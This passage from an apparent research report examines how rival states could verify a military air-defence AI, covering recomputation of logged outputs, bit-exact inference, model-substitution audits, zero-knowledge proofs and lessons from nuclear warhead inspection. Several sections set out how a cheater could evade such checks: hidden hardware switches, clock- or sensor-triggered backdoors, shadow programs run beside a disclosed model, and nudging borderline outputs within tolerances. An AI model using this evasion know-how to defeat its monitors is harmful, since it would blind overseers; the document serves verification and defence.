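Ansari argues that hardware should instead meet a standard closer to that of nuclear inspections. Even if it can't be tamper-proof, it should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves signs an inspector can find. With the payoffs used earlier, swapping the program stops being attractive to A once B has a better than even chance of catching the swap in time to respond. Seals and enclosures might give B that chance even where proof is impossible. But catching a swap in time is difficult for air defence. If inspectors check the seals once a year, A could break one, load another program and use it months before anyone looked.

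## Can a rival check the deployed model by recomputing its outputs?

B can also check what A's batteries decided, without relying on the chips inside them. A records the inputs and outputs for every alarm, and B later runs the disclosed program on some of those inputs to see whether it gives the same outputs.

1. For every alarm, A's network stores the sensor inputs, the program version and the output ("fire" or "hold").
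2. At the end of the day, A puts the records into a Merkle tree and sends B the root as a cryptographic commitment.
3. B picks some records at random. It must wait for the root before choosing, or A could correct those records and leave the rest false.
4. A opens the chosen records and shows that they belong to the tree.
5. B reruns the disclosed program on the recorded inputs and compares the outputs.

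Recomputation tests the fourth claim in the chain, that the disclosed build produced these outputs. A stolen signing key doesn't help A, because it can't change the result of a calculation that B repeats. But B needs physical evidence that the records show what the battery received and sent, and A will want the rerun done somewhere that protects its sensor data.

Customers of AI companies usually can't rerun large models (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*), but a government has the resources to. Rerunning the short gate takes almost no time and gives an exact answer, but rerunning a trained model may produce different outputs even if A is honest.

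### Why honest runs differ

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4.

- **(100 + 0.4) + 0.4:** the first sum is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 again gives the same result, 100.
- **100 + (0.4 + 0.4):** the small numbers add up to 0.8. The total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

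If the network fires when the total exceeds 100.5, whether it fires depends on the order of addition. Real processors keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller. But a large model performs billions of additions, and errors in each layer carry over to the next.

A GPU splits long sums among many units that work at the same time. The split depends on the GPU model, the software version and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). The same radar track can therefore give a slightly different result on a busy night than on a quiet one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large language model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although it always chose its top-scoring word.

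Such differences give a cheating A an excuse, because it can blame any mismatch on rounding.

### Reproducing every bit

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that most of this variation isn't random. Repeated runs gave identical results when the GPU model, the software, the number format, the division of work between GPUs and the batch size stayed the same, even on different cards of the same model at two cloud companies. The only random variation came from a few routines for compressed models, which let parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Switching to another routine removed it.

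Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of an NVIDIA GPU. The test model was Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In one of the model's two main types of block, the program's results exactly matched those of four GPUs from three hardware generations (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). In the other, more complicated type, none of 71 million intermediate values differed. B would therefore not need to own the same GPUs as A.

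A would have to record five things:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights
- how the work is divided between GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. With this information, B can treat any mismatch as a sign that A's account is wrong or that a machine malfunctioned.

Rounding errors can expose work that A has hidden. If a server secretly processes extra inputs alongside the declared ones, the larger batch often changes the last digits of the declared results. This doesn't always work, since some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size often made no difference for inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

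The imitation program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most of the largest models are of this type. The program also covers only NVIDIA hardware, so someone would have to write a new one if A's batteries used military chips.

A could avoid the rounding problem by using whole numbers throughout, because their sum is the same in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes software that does this. The software produced the same output hash on two very different types of processor, and a model with 106 billion parameters gave identical results on one machine and when split across three. But converting a model to whole numbers can change its decisions. In a test on a small model, the converted version disagreed with the original on 3 of 512 top choices. Karim doesn't claim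 that the method is faster than ordinary software, but speed should matter little for detectors with a few thousand weights. A should therefore build them with whole numbers from the start.

### Allowing for small differences

If exact matching isn't possible, B has to decide how much difference to accept. Karvonen and colleagues do this statistically for language models. Such a model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to each score and picks the highest. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so two computers with the same seed add the same noise. B reruns the model with A's seed and calculates, for each token,

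difference = (noisy score of B's top choice) − (noisy score of the token A recorded)

The difference is zero if both chose the same token, which happened for over 98% of tokens in honest runs. It is usually small if rounding changed the choice between nearly tied tokens, and tends to be larger if A used another model. B averages the differences over many tokens.

In tests on three models, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish the original almost perfectly from a version with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Detecting smaller changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs, the standard method couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness in one of the models, or an occasional sampling error.

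An air-defence model that only answers "fire" or "hold" gives B one token per alarm, so 300 tokens would mean 300 alarms. A variant of the method needs far fewer tokens, because A also records a compressed copy of the model's internal values. Two tokens were then enough to detect the 4-bit version. But these values don't prove that the model produced the recorded output, because A could write any output it liked, run the disclosed model over it and record the correct internal values.

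Averaging works well for detecting a change that affects many outputs. The method caps the difference for each token so that rare outliers don't dominate the average. B should therefore examine large differences one by one, since one of them could be an order to launch.

B must also expect false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues compared methods at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, monthly checks of 100 batteries would produce about one false alarm a month even if A were honest, which two governments that distrust each other could hardly tolerate.

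Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, set a tolerance for each operation in the model instead of for the final output. They ran each model on several types of GPU, measured how much each operation's results varied, and tripled the measured range for safety. If B's rerun differs by more than the tolerance, A and B compare intermediate results, narrowing the search until they isolate the first operation on which they disagree. Halving the search each round would take about ten rounds for a model with 1,000 operations. A committee then needs to check only that operation. Recording the data this requires added 0.3% to the response time of an 8-billion-parameter model.

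A cheater could try to change the final answer by making many small alterations, each within the tolerance. Yao and colleagues tried this on three models and never succeeded, even with looser tolerances. When they used calculated worst-case limits instead of measured ones, the attack succeeded in up to 59% of attempts against one model. Calculated limits that hold with about 99.9% confidence reduced the success rate to at most 2.4%.

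The committee must have an honest majority, so A and B would have to agree on its members. Any tolerance also lets A manipulate borderline alarms. If "fire" and "hold" have nearly the same score, A can choose either and stay within the tolerance.

### Audits that see only the answers

Customers of AI companies usually see only a model's answers, and a company can save money by secretly using a cheaper model for some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to catch this. Classifiers trained on the text of the answers were no better than guessing at distinguishing a model from its compressed version, with about 50% accuracy. A statistical test that compared many answers worked better on larger models, but it too was no better than chance when the compressed version answered 20% of requests. A company could also recognise test questions and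 send them to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a more sensitive audit. It runs the claimed model locally to measure how surprising each answer would be from that model, adjusts for settings that honest companies vary, and counts the answers that still look unusual. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees. The table gives the chance of catching a company that claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B but answers some ordinary user requests with another model.

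| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer** | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| **Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model** | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from a third-party provider** | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform** | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The audit wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time.

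*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their most frequent answers differ from model to model. In a study of 165 models, using 40 combinations of question and language, the method rejected genuine models 7.3% of the time and accepted impostors at the same rate. With about 120 one-word queries, the error rate was 10.6%.

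These audits would help B very little. A's batteries don't process inputs from the public, so A would know which inputs came from inspectors. A would also probably substitute a slightly retrained copy of the disclosed model rather than another developer's product, and substitutes that similar are the hardest to detect. The audits are much better suited to catching companies that cheat often to save money.

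### Proofs that keep the model secret

If A won't disclose its model, B can't rerun it. A could instead publish a cryptographic commitment to the model and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed model gave the recorded output. Some designs hide the model's instructions and intermediate reasoning as well as its weights.

These proofs were too slow for most uses until recently. In *Sable*, Solberg (November 2026) reported a system much faster than 2024's zkLLM and described another, Anthropic's FlashProve.

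| System | Model | Time on one GPU | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **zkLLM** | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass | Yes |
| **Sable** | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| **FlashProve** | 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion used per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as ordinary software takes to read the same input. That is a heavy computing load for a company with millions of customers but a light one for an arms control inspection. zkLLM would have taken nine days on one GPU to produce a thousand proofs. FlashProve could process a thousand inputs of 1,024 tokens each in under three hours,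 though by default it proves only one output token for each, which would be enough for a model that answers "fire" or "hold".

Sable and FlashProve prove the results of a whole-number version of the model. In one test, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. A would therefore have to run the whole-number version in its batteries, or the proof would be about a different model.

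Song proposes proofs for models that use ordinary arithmetic. To reduce the work, the proofs check only random parts of the calculation. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the output tokens and always pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much work. Even a 10% limit would be far too loose for B, since changing "hold" to "fire" means replacing only one token.

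As Song explains, such a proof shows that the provider has a valid calculation, but not which processor performed it. A could let a secret program control the battery, run the disclosed model separately, and prove the disclosed model's result whenever the two agreed. Recomputation has the same weakness. Karvonen and colleagues note that a company that cheats to save money loses those savings if it also runs the correct model to fake its internal values. A isn't cheating to save money, so the cost of running two programs wouldn't deter it.

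### How many records to check

The formula for random tests of a model also works for records. If a share p of A's records is false, meaning that the disclosed program would have given a different output, the chance that n random checks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Records checked, all correct | Largest share of false records, with 95% confidence |
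|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The required sample size doesn't depend on the total number of records, as long as that total is much larger than the sample, so the check takes little computation. Cankaya considers a check of 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. It would have a 96% chance of catching a cheater who falsifies one record in a thousand. The calculation would take a day on about three high-end server processors, or at least thirty if they had to emulate a GPU.

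### The deviation that happens once

Suppose A's network handles 1,000 alarms a day, mostly birds, balloons and off-course aircraft. That makes 365,000 records a year. If B checks 3,000 of them at random and finds no mismatch, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% are false. But 0.1% of 365,000 is 365 records. If only one record is false, B has a 0.8% chance of picking it.

B could check all the records. For the gate and its small detectors, this would take very little compute, and B would find every false record. B wouldn't find a secret rule that A hasn't used yet.

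For example, A's hidden program might follow the two-sensor rule in peacetime but accept a single sensor at the highest alert level. If that alert level never occurs during the year, all 365,000 records are correct. As with random tests of a model, the 95% bound covers only situations like the ones B checked. Even if one alarm in ten million came at the highest alert level, B would need about 30 million checks for a 95% chance of including one, and A's network would take 82 years to produce that many records.

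B could ask for drills in which A's batteries receive simulated crisis data. The drill would have to be indistinguishable from a real crisis, because a hidden program that detected the drill could follow the disclosed procedure until it was over. If the launchers stay connected, the drill could end in a real launch, but if A disconnects them, the program may be able to detect the drill.

Recomputation would be more useful after an incident. Suppose A's network shoots down one of B's airliners and A calls it an accident. If B holds a cryptographic commitment to that day's records, A can reveal those records and B can run the disclosed program on the same inputs. If the program does not order a launch, B knows that the disclosed procedure did not produce the real one. If it does, the disclosed procedure may have been at fault, provided that the recorded inputs are genuine. B might respond very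 differently in the two cases.

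## What did nuclear arms control learn about trusting inspection equipment?

Recomputation after an incident depends on genuine recordings, so B would want to attach its own recorder to A's sensors and launchers. A would worry that the recorder also copied details of its radar. If A supplied the recorder instead, B would worry that it left out incriminating alarms. Weapons scientists have struggled with the same conflict since the late 1980s, when they began designing devices to check nuclear warheads.

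Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle 100 warheads. The state brings out 100 closed containers, and inspectors must find out whether they hold warheads or dummies. The plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a warhead emits gamma rays and neutrons, which a detector can pick up from a few metres away. But a full measurement also contains clues to the weapon's design. The state wants to keep the design secret for its own sake, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

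Past treaties mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers instead of warheads (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Radiation detectors played only a small part. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and both travelled in closed canisters. American inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons outside the canister, because the SS-20's three warheads gave a different pattern from the SS-25's single one. New START, which expired in early 2026, allowed simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Neither treaty required anyone to prove that an object was a warhead.

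### Why both sides want the last look

The host, which owns the warheads, has to make sure that a detector is safe to use near them and leaks no secrets, which arms controllers call certification. The inspectors have to make sure that the detector reports what it measures, which is called authentication. Brotz, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, notes in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that both processes check that the equipment does everything the two sides agreed on and nothing more.

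Authentication and certification are each fairly easy alone. They are hard to combine because each side wants to be the last to examine the detector in private, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) of Los Alamos National Laboratory explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. Alone with the detector, the host can add a switch that makes dummy warheads pass, and the inspectors can add a memory chip that saves the full measurement. Inspectors would like to open the detector after it is used, but the host won't let them near its electronics once it has measured a real warhead.

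Brotz therefore treats equipment as coming from whichever side last had sole control of it. A detector that inspectors bought from an ordinary supplier counts as the host's if it is left overnight in the host's storeroom without an inspector present.

New START's rules gave the host country plenty of access to neutron counters that inspectors brought with them, according to Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*. Inspectors sent the counters 30 days ahead, and the host could partly dismantle them in an eight-hour examination with an inspector present. The host also stored them between uses. The inspectors mainly checked that the counters responded to a radioactive source, and did little or no testing of the software for tampering. Both governments accepted this for a simple counter, but Vavrek and colleagues expect that measurements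 on warheads would need much stricter checks.

### Reducing a measurement to a green or red light

An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes in the secret measurement and gives out only an agreed result, usually pass or fail. One of the best-known designs came from the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways to monitor material from dismantled weapons. Mayhew (2021) describes the system in *Verification Is Possible*. The host would put a closed container into a large box, which would answer three questions:

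1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is the plutonium weapons-grade?
3. Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

A gamma-ray detector supplied the first two answers, and a neutron counter supplied the third. The inspectors would see a green or red light for each question. In its secure mode, the system shut down if anyone opened it.

Questions like these test an item's attributes, so a lump of weapons-grade plutonium that was never part of a warhead could pass. The alternative is to compare each item with a template, which is a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) does this with only 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in one energy range. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) trace TRIS to a system that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas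 had used since 1994 to identify plutonium cores in their containers.

A template catches more fakes, but it is secret and someone has to store it. Inspectors also need to know that the warhead used to make the template was real. Høibråten (2011), a Norwegian defence scientist, calls this the "initialisation problem" in *NWS and NNWS*. Glaser and colleagues suggest that inspectors choose the reference warhead themselves, perhaps straight from a missile. This is sensible because a state that kept dummies on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent.

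Certification went better than authentication. Glaser and colleagues know of one case in which the United States certified an information barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors. The visitors had no way to authenticate it, so they had to take the result on trust.

The Trilateral Initiative ended before it solved this problem. Mayhew explains that if the IAEA had supplied the equipment, either the American or the Russian government could have rejected it without giving a reason, or kept it. The three parties agreed that they would have to design, build and test the equipment together. New administrations in Washington and Moscow then decided to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea, who had run the IAEA's side, put it. American and Russian scientists kept testing a prototype until 2010 and satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have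 had to authenticate it.

### Hidden switches

The trusted processor is the part of an information barrier that turns the measurement into a yes or no. Sandia built one, and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIITF evaluated it and then designed its own. *Trusted Processor*, by Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues from both laboratories, discusses the main threat to the inspectors, a hidden switch that lets a device work correctly in every test but give false results in actual use. Tolk (2007), also of Sandia, warns in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that performance testing will not detect such a switch.

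A hidden switch needs a mechanism that alters the result and a channel that activates it. Kryukov and colleagues were confident that inspectors with full documentation would find any such mechanism in the software, provided that the software was short and written in assembly language, which corresponds directly to the processor's instructions. They were not confident about the hardware, because a chip's documentation doesn't show the actual silicon, which might contain a "shadow processor" that monitors the real one and corrects its output.

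They assumed that a shadow processor might exist and designed the system to prevent anyone from activating it. They put the electronics in a shielded housing with filters on the cables. Detectors inside could reset the processor and erase its data if they picked up a suspicious signal, or if someone opened the housing during a measurement. They decided against jamming possible signals, because a box that emitted noise would make people suspicious. They also fixed the time before the result appeared, since the processing time could reveal information about the plutonium's composition.

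Shielding only blocks triggers that come from outside. Vavrek and colleagues programmed an attack that uses the detector's own clock to run only during the hour of the inspection. During that hour it duplicates 10% of the recorded gamma rays, so that a warhead missing 10% of its nuclear material looks complete. Checking the hash of the analysis program would not expose the attack, because the false code is in a separate software library. The inspected item could also be the trigger, for instance if the host added a small radioactive source to the container. A backdoored AI model poses the same problem, because its trigger arrives through the ordinary sensor feed.

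To catch such attacks, Vavrek and colleagues feed the detector a secret series of random settings, including different clock times, before handing it to the host. When they get it back, they repeat the series and look for differences. This exposed both types of tampering they tried. But it works only if the host returns the detector, which is unlikely if it may still contain warhead data.

### Building ten devices and choosing one

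MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that gives both sides a last look, though not at the same device.

1. Both sides design the device together, and neither may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand.
2. The host builds several copies and certifies all of them.
3. The inspectors pick one copy at random to use and one or more to take home. The rest go into storage under both sides' seals.
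4. In their own laboratory, the inspectors take apart the copies they brought home.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the host's facility.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

The host can let the inspectors dissect the copies they take home because those have never measured a warhead.

Suppose the host makes ten devices and secretly alters one. The inspectors choose one to use and three to dissect. There is a 10% chance that they use the altered device, a 30% chance that they dissect it, and a 60% chance that it stays in storage. Altering more devices raises both the host's chance of getting a false result and its risk of discovery.

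| Altered devices out of ten | Inspectors use an altered one | Inspectors dissect at least one | Inspectors use one and dissect none |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| **2** | 20% | 53% | 13% |
| **5** | 50% | 92% | 6% |
| **10** | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last column gives the host's chance of cheating undetected, which never exceeds about 13%. If the inspectors dissected only one device, the host could raise that chance to 28% by altering five.

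Random sampling did much worse when A had altered one processor out of 500, because A could put that processor where A needed it. Here the inspectors choose which device to use, so the host can't direct the altered one to the inspection that matters.

These odds hold only if dissection reveals every alteration and nobody touches the chosen device between the draw and the measurement. The first condition is doubtful for dopant changes that leave a chip's wiring intact. MacArthur and colleagues add that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and they explicitly exclude the case that matters most to B, in which one side isn't committed to the agreement.

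### Other ways to share control

Tolk recommends "blind buys", anonymous purchases of chips and compilers on the open market, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter. Ideally, the buyers get enough chips for the whole inspection regime from a single production lot, which makes comparison easier.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, by Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), describes an inspection device split between the two sides. The host supplies the hardware that handles secret data, and the inspectors supply the program that runs on it. Each side also supplies its own unit for receiving the result. The host can be sure that the hardware contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspectors know what the program should do. But the inspectors' program runs on the host's chip, so the design doesn't by itself rule out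 a shadow processor.

From 2007 onward, the United Kingdom and Norway tested joint design of inspection equipment, in the first such project between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state. Each country built a prototype of an agreed design. At first the device only recognised cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in that posed no secrecy risk. Later it could tell whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeded a threshold, and the partners tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, nevertheless calls it a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. The partners found that authenticating equipment and keeping track of it afterwards took elaborate, time-consuming procedures.

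Their exercises also showed that a good detector helps little if the inspectors don't understand the container it is used on. In 2010, British officials played the host and Norwegians the inspectors. According to a presentation by the UK government (2012), the host insisted on supplying and operating the information barrier but agreed to random selection. For security reasons, the host wouldn't explain how the warhead container was built, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals and detector would work on it or whether the host could fool the measurement.

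Seals and tags are meant to show whether anyone has opened or swapped a device while the inspectors were away. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) points out that they work best alongside cameras, because the host then has to defeat both at once. Høibråten reports that in the British-Norwegian exercises, some seals didn't suit the surfaces they had to stick to, and the inspectors relied on seals only for short periods. Vavrek and colleagues assume, as a precaution rather than a finding, that a host can defeat most existing seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace.

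### A processor too old to suspect

Kouzes and colleagues had already advised choosing an older, simpler processor over a newer one full of unnecessary features. Kütt and Glaser (2019) took this much further in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, building an information barrier around the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers. It has 4,237 transistors and circuit features of about 8 microns, which is coarse by modern standards.

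Their prototype consists of an Apple IIe computer, two plug-in cards and an ordinary gamma-ray detector. It sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the count in each range, Mᵢ, with the template's count, Tᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

An item passes if this sum stays below an agreed threshold. A measurement stops after 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate. The device clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, in 150 measurements of each. The program is only about 4,000 bytes long.

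Kütt and Glaser give two main reasons to trust such a chip. It has so little capacity that hiding a useful backdoor in it would be extremely difficult, and its designers in the 1970s can hardly have planned to sabotage an inspection device specified decades later. Hobbyists have since reconstructed the whole circuit from photographs and built a working copy out of individual transistors.

The second argument applies to the original design but not to every chip labeled "6502". A company still makes the processor, and a state could put a newly altered chip into an old package. Kütt and Glaser therefore want to use an X-ray microscope to compare the chips with the known circuit, or to establish how old the chips are. The device's other electronics need checking too, including the part that converts the detector's pulses into numbers.

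Glaser and colleagues also took the template out of permanent electronic storage. The host punches it into a paper card, together with random padding, and the device displays the card's hash when it reads it. The hash is a cryptographic commitment, which the inspectors check at every later inspection. If the host agrees to reveal part of the template, it can cover the card with a mask that leaves only certain holes visible.

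### Comparing warheads without recording them

The punched card still contains the secret, and a computer still has to read it. Zero-knowledge warhead comparison is a way to avoid this. Inspectors learn whether two items match, and ideally nothing else.

In one design, a beam of neutrons passes through an item, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point. Before the measurement, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every total to the same number, such as 1,000.

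| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secret starting count** | 700 | 300 | 550 |
| **Added by a genuine warhead** | 300 | 700 | 450 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Added by a dummy** | 300 | 500 | 450 |
| **Total for a dummy** | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

The inspectors see only the totals. If the item is genuine, every total is 1,000, which reveals nothing about the warhead's shape. The detectors don't need electronics, and no device records the measurement of a genuine warhead on its own.

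A dishonest host could raise the second starting count to 500, and the dummy would pass. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under test. A set adjusted for the dummy would give a total of 1,200 behind the reference warhead. The host therefore has a one-in-two chance of being caught in each round, and about a 3% chance of going undetected through five rounds. If the item is a dummy, the totals reveal some information, so the method fully protects only an honest host.

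Mayhew and colleagues consider zero-knowledge methods promising because they combine authentication with an information barrier. They caution that the systems are complex and that government negotiators don't know them well. Inspectors still need a genuine reference warhead.

### What carries over to military AI

Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted inspection system. In April 2026, Mayhew and colleagues called the existing systems somewhat mature, but no treaty had yet used one. This is partly political, since no treaty has required one. The record is still discouraging, because the device only has to give a yes-or-no result about a metal object, and its designers could make it as simple as they liked.

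The accelerators that run large AI models can't be nearly as simple. They contain billions of transistors, and one billion is about 236,000 times as many as a 6502 has. B has no realistic way to check every transistor in such a chip, and researchers keep finding flaws in current ones. B would also have to keep checking for much longer than warhead inspectors do. They measure a warhead for a few minutes and can then follow the sealed container to the place where workers dismantle the warhead. A's air defence has to run for years, and A could replace its software in seconds.

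Comparing secret files is easier than comparing warheads, because it can be done with hashes instead of neutron beams. But B still has to find out which file commands the interceptors, which is its own version of the initialisation problem.

The methods from nuclear arms control fit the gate much better than the large model. A 6502 could easily combine the gate's four yes-or-no inputs, but running the detectors that feed the gate would be harder. The 6502 has no instruction for multiplication, so each multiplication takes roughly 150 clock cycles. At a million cycles per second, a network with 4,000 weights would need about 0.6 seconds for one reading, if it used each weight once. That might be fast enough for a few radar values, but full infrared images would need a faster chip.

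The gate also avoids the obstacle that held back the warhead devices, because A has already disclosed its program and the computer that runs it has few secrets to protect. If the computer erases its sensor data when it loses power, B's inspectors could remove one from a battery after months of service and take it apart, which inspectors can't do with a detector that has measured a warhead.

Suppose A builds 110 identical gate computers for 100 batteries. B picks ten at random to take home, then randomly assigns the other 100 to the batteries. If A has altered one computer, that computer has less than a 1% chance of going to the battery A wants. If A has altered 50, B has a 99.8% chance of taking home at least one altered computer. After that, B's assurance depends on whether A can open or replace a gate computer between inspections without B noticing.

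## Could the AI run on neutral ground or under joint guard?

Assigning gate computers to batteries at random does B little good if A can replace them after the inspectors leave. B could prevent that by never leaving A alone with the computers. The two states could keep them in a neutral country, or in rooms on A's territory that guards from both states watch. Less intrusively, A could run its computers alone and share only the place where both states check what the computers did.

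| Who can... | AI runs in a neutral country | AI runs in A under joint guard | Only the checking is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **see the data** | A; B or the host only by defeating the site's security | A; B's guards see the equipment but not the data | A; B receives hashes and verdicts |
| **stop the AI** | A, B or the host | A, and B's guards if they hold a key or switch | A |
| **alter the AI** | A and B together | A and B together, until A expels the guards | A, though B may find out later |
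| **destroy the AI** | A, B or the host | A, and B's guards if they have the means | A; either side could destroy the checking equipment |

Neutral hosting and joint guarding would both stop A from quietly changing the program. They could also let foreigners switch off A's air defence.

### A data centre that neither side controls

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a "neutral mutually verified data center" run by a third country or an international institution. Both rivals would inspect and monitor it, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. Since either rival might fear a raid on the building, each might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device that stores data, without asking the other.

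The centre would mainly check A's computations. A's own computers would produce cryptographic commitments to their programs, inputs and outputs as they worked. A would later bring the original data to the centre. Software that both sides had read would confirm there that the data matched the commitments and test whether A had followed the rules, and B would learn only the result.

Human assessors could decide questions that the software couldn't settle. They would send out one bit per judgement, perhaps with a flag that both sides could see from far outside the building. But nobody can wipe a person's memory, so in extreme cases the assessors might have to live and work in isolation for years.

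Harack and colleagues also consider running AI systems at the centre. This would simplify the checks, because the data would never have to leave the building. It would also make a state's pledge more believable, because the state could lose the computers it kept abroad if it left the agreement. Rivals could increase what they stand to lose by moving more of their computing power to neutral ground in equal steps.

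Software that keeps each party's data private already works between cooperative parties. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code before it ran on private data from several organisations. Harack shares the doubts about whether chip-based protection of this kind would withstand attacks by great powers, so the neutral centre also needs guards and inspections.

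Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but acknowledge that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They expect that about five years of serious effort would make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, but that even then verification of AI-enabled weapons would be limited. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and advise states to start on it early. They add that physical access, such as inspectors visiting data centres, can often make up for missing technology.

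### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheater who defeated one would still have to get past the others. A's air defence looks quite different from the projects they designed the layers for, which use thousands of AI chips for months.

| Layer | How it works | Difficulty in A's air defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The chip signs a record of its work | A owns the chips and can attack them |
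| **Network taps** | Separate devices copy the data that machines exchange | A might send orders by another route |
| **Analog sensors** | Meters compare power use with the declared work | A one-sensor gate uses about as much power as a two-sensor gate |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff can report violations safely | A's soldiers could face treason charges |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | A can confine the secret to a few people |
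| **National intelligence** | B spies on A | B presumably does this already |

The layers that depend on people need relatively little preparation. The technical layers will probably be possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. Costs also differ greatly. If existing chips turned out to be insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to existing machines, but monitoring the whole industry precisely might take millions of devices. A tap on a fast connection could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to record only samples of the traffic.

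Scale would be a much smaller problem for B. A hundred batteries with a few cables each would need only hundreds of taps, and a gate that receives four yes-or-no signals produces hardly any data. Precision would be the bigger problem. Baker and colleagues consider taps and sensors most suitable where it doesn't matter much if a small fraction of computing goes undeclared, but in A's network that fraction could be one computer that launches interceptors.

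The scheme also includes a small "trusted cluster" for analysing A's data. B supplies, guards and operates the computers inside a room, while A controls everything around them, blocking radio signals, searching people as they leave and limiting how much information gets out. B can then trust the calculation, and A can be fairly confident that its secrets stay in the room.

### An audit room and a stream of hashes

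Cankaya's 2026 draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes in more detail how rivals could share only the checking. The design is for commercial AI data centres, but suppose A used it for the headquarters servers that run its secret model.

1. **A encloses the servers.** Their only connection to the outside passes through a network tap that B relies on.
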